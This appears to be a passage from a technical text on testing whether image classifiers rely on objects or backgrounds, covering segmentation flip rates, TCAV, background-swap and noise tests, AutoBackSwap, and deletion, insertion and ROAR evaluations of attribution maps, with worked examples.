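Segmentation networks label every pixel, so we can check separately where they locate an object and which class they assign to it. In *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on two datasets, each with two kinds of animal and a background class. One was a version of Waterbirds, with birds in front of land or water, and the other was a set of COCO photographs of cats and dogs indoors or outdoors. During training, the setting was either unrelated to the animal or matched it in 95% of the images. The test images contained every combination of animal and setting equally often.

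Each pixel of a cat or dog counts as correct if the network gives it the right label, flipped if the network labels it as the other animal, and missed if the network labels it as background. If a dog covers 1,000 pixels and the network labels 700 of them "dog", 250 "cat" and 50 "background", the flip rate is 25% and the miss rate is 5%. The network has detected 95% of the dog's pixels as animal but labeled only 70% of them correctly as dog.

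The table gives results for ordinary training with two encoders, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the transformer MiT-B2.

| Dataset and encoder | Flipped, no correlation | Flipped, 95% correlation | Missed, no correlation | Missed, 95% correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 5.7% | 12.6% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Birds, MiT-B2 | 6.1% | 10.0% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| Cats and dogs, ResNet-50 | 8.4% | 11.6% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
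| Cats and dogs, MiT-B2 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 7.4% | 8.3% |

On the birds, the correlation raised the flip rate much more than the miss rate, with both encoders and all four training methods the researchers tried. The networks still found the birds but mislabeled them more often. The evidence from cats and dogs is weaker. Over the whole test set, the flip rate rose in six of the eight settings and fell in the other two, although Achara and colleagues describe the effect as consistent for the combinations that were rare in training.

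Two further findings suggest why relevance on an object doesn't rule out the use of context. When Achara and colleagues replaced the background with a uniform colour, networks trained on correlated data still tended to flip more than the others, mostly on the birds. The correlation had apparently changed how they processed the animal itself. The researchers also averaged the network's internal features over the animal's pixels only, and a linear classifier could predict from these averages whether the background was land or water. A map could therefore show relevance on the bird even if the network used the water, as with the cells over the side of a bus.

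This supports the general point that a model can find an object and misname it because of its surroundings. It doesn't show how often this happens in classifiers, or what their attribution maps look like when it does. Achara and colleagues computed no attribution maps, and the outline a segmentation network draws is its output, not an explanation of that output. Training with masks also forces such a network to find the object, whereas a classifier trained only on labels doesn't have to, so its map might move to the background in the same situation.

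The practical advice is easier to apply to classifiers. Achara and colleagues recommend reporting errors of identity separately from errors of location, which a team can do by listing the images with a high localisation score and a wrong answer. They also found that flips were concentrated in images where the network gave the two classes similar probabilities. They measured this by leaving out the background class and computing the entropy of the remaining probabilities, which is 0.69 for an even split and 0.20 for 95% against 5%. The measure needs no labels, so it can flag uncertain predictions in a new domain, but it would not flag red buses that a classifier confidently mislabels.

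### Concept-based methods

A more direct way to find out *which* property matters is to name one and measure how much the classifier depends on it. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) does this in four steps.

1. Collect images that have the property, for example yellow vehicles, and images that don't.
2. Record the activations of one layer of the network for all of them, and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. Its weights form a vector $v$ that points towards "more yellow".
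3. For each image of the class in question, compute the rate at which the class score changes when the activations move in that direction:

$$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v$$

where $a(x)$ are the activations for image $x$ and $h$ is the rest of the network, which turns them into the class score.

4. Report the share of these images for which $S$ is positive.

In the yellow bus example, let the activations be $r$ and $g$. Red and yellow vehicles differ only in green, so $v=(0,1)$. The gradient of the bus score is $(1,2)$, so $S=2$ for every bus and the TCAV score is 1. The gradient of the truck score is $(2,0)$, so $S=0$ for every truck. TCAV detects the shortcut, which none of the localisation scores did.

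The example is easy because the user already suspects colour. When Adebayo and colleagues tested for the tag and the stripes, TCAV detected both, and it gave fewer false alarms than the attribution maps. It did not detect the blurred background, even when they tested for it. When they tested only concepts that a radiologist would use, such as the wrist or particular finger joints, the TCAV scores didn't differ detectably between networks with and without a shortcut.

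This limit may matter less under domain shift than in their study. A team with images from both domains can compare them, list differences such as colour, sharpness or lighting, and test each one. It still has to choose the example images carefully. If all the yellow vehicles in the collection are buses, the vector $v$ also points towards the shape of a bus, and a high score is weak evidence that the classifier uses colour. The collection needs yellow cars and buses in other colours, which may not exist in the source domain.

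Other methods try to find the concepts automatically. ACE cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. Adebayo and colleagues tried several segmentation algorithms, which isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples and were ineffective for the stripes and the blur. Since a segment is a region, ACE also has difficulty with properties that have no region of their own. Cardozo and colleagues tested another method, which reads a fixed set of concepts from the network's activations. Its Explainer Divergence Score was lower than that of the heatmaps in five of six comparisons. It scored higher only for noise on dSprites (0.74 against 0.72), where the signal covers the whole image.

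If the images have labels for both the class and the suspected shortcut, a team can also examine single neurons, as Barsbey and colleagues did. For each neuron they take the class with the highest mean activation, $\pi_{\max}$, and compare it with the mean for the other classes, $\pi_{\text{rest}}$. With $\rho$ for the share of that class's images that activate the neuron at all, selectivity is roughly

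$$\rho\,\frac{\pi_{\max}-\pi_{\text{rest}}}{\pi_{\max}+\pi_{\text{rest}}}$$

If 90% of the threes activate a neuron, and its mean activation is 4 for threes and 1 for other digits, its selectivity for threes is 0.9 × (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.54. Using colour labels instead of digit labels gives its selectivity for colour. The test images must include every digit in every colour, because otherwise a neuron that responds to colour would seem to respond to the digit. The measure describes what the neurons respond to, but the network's answer may depend on some neurons more than others.

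DeGrave and colleagues used a method that needs no list of properties. They trained a generative network to make COVID-negative radiographs look positive and positive ones look negative, then compared each image with its altered version. The network changed the text markers and the brightness at the image borders, but also the brightness of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of the disease. An altered image shows how a region changed as well as where, so this method could reveal a difference in colour or contrast. The classifiers usually gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis, which means the changes included features they relied on. But each altered image combined several changes, so the method alone couldn't separate the effect of the markers from that of the lungs.

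## Testing reliance on the object by changing the image

Even if an attribution map assigns 70% of the relevance to a bus, it doesn't show what the classifier would predict if the bus stood in a field. The team can test this by cutting out the bus, pasting it into a field and running the classifier again. In this kind of intervention, the team changes either the object or the context, holds the other fixed and measures the output. DeGrave and colleagues did this on a small scale when they swapped text markers between radiographs.

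Two quantities summarise such tests for a set of target images:

- The swap loss is the accuracy lost when backgrounds are exchanged, $L = a_{\text{control}} - a_{\text{swapped}}$. Here $a_{\text{swapped}}$ is the accuracy when each object has a background from a randomly chosen class, and $a_{\text{control}}$ is the accuracy on comparison images with suitable backgrounds.
- The object-removed accuracy is the accuracy left when only the background remains.

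A classifier that ignores context has a swap loss of zero and does no better than guessing when the object is removed. A classifier that recognises every visible bus may still guess "bus" from an empty bus lane, so it can have a swap loss of zero and still beat guessing without the object. The swap loss is therefore the better measure of what the classifier relies on when the object is present. Neither measure detects a shortcut on the object itself, such as its paint, which moves with the object.

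### ImageNet-9

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured both quantities on nine broad classes of ImageNet photographs, including dogs, vehicles and insects. They cut out the objects with a segmentation program and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. To make each background, they filled the box around the original object with copies of a strip from the rest of the photograph.

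The table shows the percentage accuracy of three ResNet-50 networks. The first was trained on about four times as many photographs as the second, and the third was trained on objects with random backgrounds. Random guessing gives 11% accuracy.

| Test images | Large set of photographs | Smaller set of photographs | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3 | 86.0 | 73.2 |
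| Background from the same class | 89.9 | 73.8 | 71.3 |
| Background from a random class | 75.6 | 53.6 | 71.5 |
| Background only | 43.6 | 40.5 | 14.6 |
| Swap loss | 14.3 | 20.2 | −0.2 |

The second row is the control, in which the object has a different background of the right class. The first network's accuracy falls by 20.7 points between the original photographs and the random backgrounds, but it already loses 6.4 of those points in the control. Cut edges and other traces of editing probably cause most of that 6.4-point loss. Only the remaining 14.3 points measure the effect of a background from the wrong class. Xiao and colleagues found losses of 13 to 22 points for several architectures trained on the nine classes and 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet, but could not explain the difference.

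The first network has a smaller swap loss than the second but a higher object-removed accuracy. It has apparently learned more about backgrounds but depends on them less when the object is present. The third network hardly uses backgrounds, but it is 12.7 points less accurate than the second on ordinary photographs. As with the traffic signs, ignoring context lowers accuracy where the context is informative.

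Xiao and colleagues also found, for 87.5% of the objects, a background that made the network answer with the background's class. This is a worst case, since they searched for the most misleading background. They report that the second network needs the background for about 35% of the images, meaning that it is right on the original and wrong when the background is random. That figure includes mistakes caused by the editing. Accuracy already falls by 12 points with backgrounds of the right class, so the share of images for which the network needs the background is probably well below 35%.

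Accuracy with the object removed depends on how the object is removed. For the first network, it was 43.6% with copies of the background strip in the object's place, 34.0% with a black rectangle and 55.8% with a black silhouette, which preserves the object's outline. Even a rectangle reveals the object's size. A network trained only on objects against black still reached about 23% on the background-only images. The fill also matters in the opposite test, which keeps the object and removes the background, so *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses three fills for that test: black, white and random noise dominated by coarse patterns.

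### Noise on the object or on the background

Adding noise avoids cutting anything out. Moayeri and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, did this with RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes with a mask for every object. They added random noise to the object alone or to the background alone, at seven strengths, and measured the accuracy each time. If $a_{\text{obj}}$ and $a_{\text{bg}}$ are the accuracies under the two kinds of noise and $\bar a$ is their mean, relative foreground sensitivity is

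$$\text{RFS}=\frac{a_{\text{bg}}-a_{\text{obj}}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background. The denominator is the largest gap possible between the two accuracies given their mean. A network with accuracies of 0.80 under background noise and 0.60 under object noise scores 0.2/0.6 = 0.33, while one with 0.95 and 0.85 scores 0.1/0.2 = 0.50 despite the smaller gap.

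All the networks classified more than 90% of the clean test images correctly, but their RFS differed widely. ResNets with adversarial training, which makes a network resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to the image, had the lowest RFS. Networks that learned their features without class labels also tended to have low RFS.

The attribution maps did not show these differences. The average IoU between Grad-CAM maps and object masks was similar across the networks, and four other localisation scores did not rank the networks consistently. The adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS, yet their maps aligned comparatively well with the objects.

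Noise can understate how much a network relies on the object. A network that recognises a bus only by its coarse outline may tolerate heavy noise on the bus and so get a low RFS. But when Moayeri and colleagues instead replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the adversarially trained ResNets were again among the networks that lost the most accuracy. Both tests therefore suggest that these networks rely more on the background than most, which the attribution maps do not show.

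Maps and interventions agreed much better about which classes depend on the background. Background noise was especially harmful for ships and birds, the classes where low-scoring maps had highlighted water and twigs. Xiao and colleagues also show maps of two photographs in which training on random backgrounds moved relevance towards the object, as expected from the swap loss. Maps thus seem useful for finding classes and images where a network may use the background. They are less reliable for deciding which of two networks uses it more, and this includes comparing a network before and after adaptation.

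### Swapping backgrounds during training

Changed images can also be used to train the classifier. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) proposes a four-step method called AutoBackSwap.

1. People mark which patches of a few hundred training images contain the object. For Waterbirds, 287 images were enough.
2. A small network learns from these marks to separate object from background in the whole training set.
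3. An image generator fills the holes that the objects leave behind.
4. The classifier trains on objects pasted onto randomly chosen backgrounds, with changes to their size, position and angle.

The method doesn't need training images that break the link between object and background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The middle column shows results for a method by Chang and colleagues that needs a full object mask for every training image. The Waterbirds training images used here show birds only in their usual surroundings. The Spawrious rows cover three of that dataset's six settings, and Spurious Vehicles is a new synthetic dataset of four kinds of vehicle in four environments.

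| Test | Ordinary training | Chang and colleagues | AutoBackSwap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 33.4 | 79.1 | 92.2 |
| Spawrious, one background per breed, easy | 89.1 | 93.3 | 88.9 |
| Spawrious, one background per breed, medium | 34.5 | 70.4 | 72.5 |
| Spawrious, two backgrounds per breed, hard | 51.3 | 66.7 | 64.3 |
| Spurious Vehicles | 9.5 | 87.5 | 87.2 |

AutoBackSwap does much better than ordinary training wherever ordinary training fails, but no better in the easy setting. Outside Waterbirds, it does about as well as the rival method with much less labelling. Its result on Waterbirds may be partly due to the test images, which are also made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. Spawrious images are generated whole, so familiarity with pasted edges can't explain the gains there.

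The masks need to cover the whole object. When Roder and Schweighofer marked only patches that lay entirely within the bird, worst-group accuracy dropped sharply, probably because the small masks left pieces of the bird in the background images. Masks that were slightly too large did little harm. The choice of fill mattered less, with scrambled pixels or an average colour scoring only about 2 points lower than the image generator.

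A low swap loss is weaker evidence after this kind of training, because the test uses the same kind of image the classifier was trained on. Real photographs of objects in unusual places would be a better test.

### Deleting and inserting pixels in order of relevance

Background swaps test the classifier, while deletion and insertion test the map by checking whether the regions it marks affect the output. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed altering regions of an image in order of relevance because they had no objective measure of a good map. In their example, a map that exactly covers a handwritten 3 would get a perfect localisation score but wouldn't explain why the network classified the digit as a 3 rather than an 8.

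*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined the two tests that researchers now commonly use. Deletion removes the most relevant pixels first and records the probability of the class after each step. A small area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed means that the map highlighted pixels the classifier needed. Insertion starts from an image without detail and adds the most relevant pixels first, so a large area is better.

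Suppose a photograph has four equal regions, the front of a bus, its side, the road and the sky, and the classifier relies mostly on the road. One map ranks the road first, followed by the front, the side and the sky. Another ranks both parts of the bus before the road. The invented probabilities of "bus" are:

| Regions deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road first | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
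| Bus first | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The area is 0.275 for the first map, which marks the road, and 0.525 for the second, which marks the bus. A lower area is better in the deletion test, so the road map scores better, although the bus map would get the better localisation score. Petsiuk and colleagues use a similar example, a car on a road, to argue for such tests over localisation scores.

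The choice of fill affects the result, as it does in other methods that hide pixels. On a plain canvas, an inserted oval region may look like a balloon, so Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred copy of the image. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred patch. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its first steps stay close to the real image, while insertion from a black canvas begins far from it. Later deletion steps also produce images far from the real one, and the use of such images is the main objection to both tests.

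### Altered images and retraining

A classifier has not been trained on photographs with grey holes, so the probability it predicts for a class may fall because the image is unfamiliar and not because evidence is missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed that this effect can be large in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so the altered images still contained most of the information needed for the task.

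Their proposed remedy is RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). It computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the most relevant pixels with the average colour, trains new networks from scratch on the modified images and measures their accuracy. If a map is good, the replaced pixels should contain information that even the new networks need. In a test on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, accuracy fell quickly without retraining even under the worst possible ranking, which made that ranking seem to work. With retraining, accuracy held until the informative inputs began to be removed.

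On photographs, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better in ROAR than choosing pixels at random. VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients did much better.

But retraining replaces the classifier that the team wanted to examine. Suppose the original classifier recognises buses only by the road, and a faithful map marks the road. When ROAR deletes the road from all the images, the new networks learn to recognise the bus itself and their accuracy stays high, so the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluated network is a different one, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes more narrowly that ROAR mainly indicates which features matter in the dataset.

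*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the positions of the missing pixels give the new networks an additional cue. The black silhouettes in ImageNet-9 show how useful a hole's shape can be.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another problem. Blurring a finished map can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. The likely cause is that ROAR deletes more compact areas when the map is blurred. On photographs of birds, deleting a random 90% of the pixels left the new networks with 62.0% accuracy, while deleting one random rectangle of the same area left them with 5.3%. Because objects are compact too, a map that covers the whole object could do well in ROAR even if the original classifier used the background. Hooker and colleagues observed that their two best methods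 seemed to remove whole objects.

### The same objection to background swaps

A bus pasted into a field has cut edges, the wrong lighting and perhaps no shadow. These flaws add a second domain shift to the one the team wants to study. Roder and Schweighofer list unrealistic placement among the limitations of their method.

A control that pastes the object onto another background from its own class removes the average effect of cutting and pasting. Some of the effect remains because a bus fits better on another street than in a living room, and light, perspective and scale are all likely to match less well when the background comes from another class. The swap loss may therefore still overstate how much the classifier relies on context.

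Retraining doesn't help here either. The network that Xiao and colleagues trained on random backgrounds had seen pasted images in training, and its swap loss was about zero, but only because it had learned to ignore backgrounds. We therefore can't use its result to judge the network trained on ordinary photographs.

When a team compares two classifiers, each needs its own control, because a source-only model trained on clean renderings may respond differently to a rough edge than a model that has adapted to photographs. The team can also use several interventions with different side effects, such as swaps, noise and grey backgrounds. If the classifiers rank in the same order under every intervention, editing artefacts are a less likely explanation for the difference between them.

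### When the map improves and the swap loss does not

In this example, a classifier distinguishes four equally common kinds of vehicle. It is scored on the same 1,000 target photographs before and after adaptation, following the protocol for comparing two networks. All the numbers are invented.

| Measurement | Source-only model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation score (mass accuracy) | 0.45 | 0.60 |
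| Accuracy, original photographs | 60% | 70% |
| Accuracy, background from the same class | 54% | 63% |
| Accuracy, background from a random class | 42% | 49% |
| Swap loss | 12 points | 14 points |
| Accuracy, vehicle removed | 38% | 39% |

The swap loss doesn't indicate that the adapted model relies less on the background, although the team would conclude this from the localisation score alone. The loss is 22% of the control accuracy for both models, and the accuracy without a vehicle is still well above the 25% expected from guessing. With 1,000 photographs, each loss has a margin of error of roughly 3 points, so the small rise in the loss may be chance, but a large fall is unlikely.

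One possible reading is that the model uses the vehicle more and the background as much as before. Mass accuracy is the share of relevance that falls on the vehicle, so it rises from 0.45 to 0.60 if the relevance on the vehicle rises from 45 to 82 units while the relevance on the background stays at 55. To check this reading, the team can measure how far the margin (the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class) falls when it swaps the background, and how far it falls when it replaces the vehicle and leaves the background alone. If this reading is right, only the second effect should have grown. Margins are more informative than classification accuracy here because they can change even when the predicted class doesn't.

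If neither effect has changed, the map has probably moved without a matching change in the model's computation. With Grad-CAM, the averaged gradients may put relevance on parts of the vehicle that the model doesn't use. In that case, a method that is exact for the architecture would show no improvement. If it shows the same improvement, the cells over the vehicle may carry information about the road. The team can test this by swapping the background and measuring how much the activations in those cells change.

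The average may also hide a real improvement. The adapted model classifies 630 of the control images correctly, 90 more than the source-only model. Suppose these include all 540 that the source-only model got right, and that the swap now makes the model fail on 80 of those 540 instead of 120. If it also fails on 60 of the 90 new ones, the total loss is 140, or 14 points. The adapted model would then rely less on the background for vehicles the source-only model already recognised, but use the road to recognise some difficult new ones. Splitting the photographs into these two groups would show this. The team should form the groups with one same-class background and measure the losses with another. Otherwise, the source-only model's lucky answers would inflate its loss.

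Finally, the pasted images may have caused the result, if the adapted model is more sensitive than the source-only model to mismatched light or scale. Tests with noise or grey backgrounds would give some indication, but real photographs of vehicles away from roads would be more convincing. If the adapted model loses less accuracy on those photographs than the source-only model does, the swap test failed to detect a real improvement.
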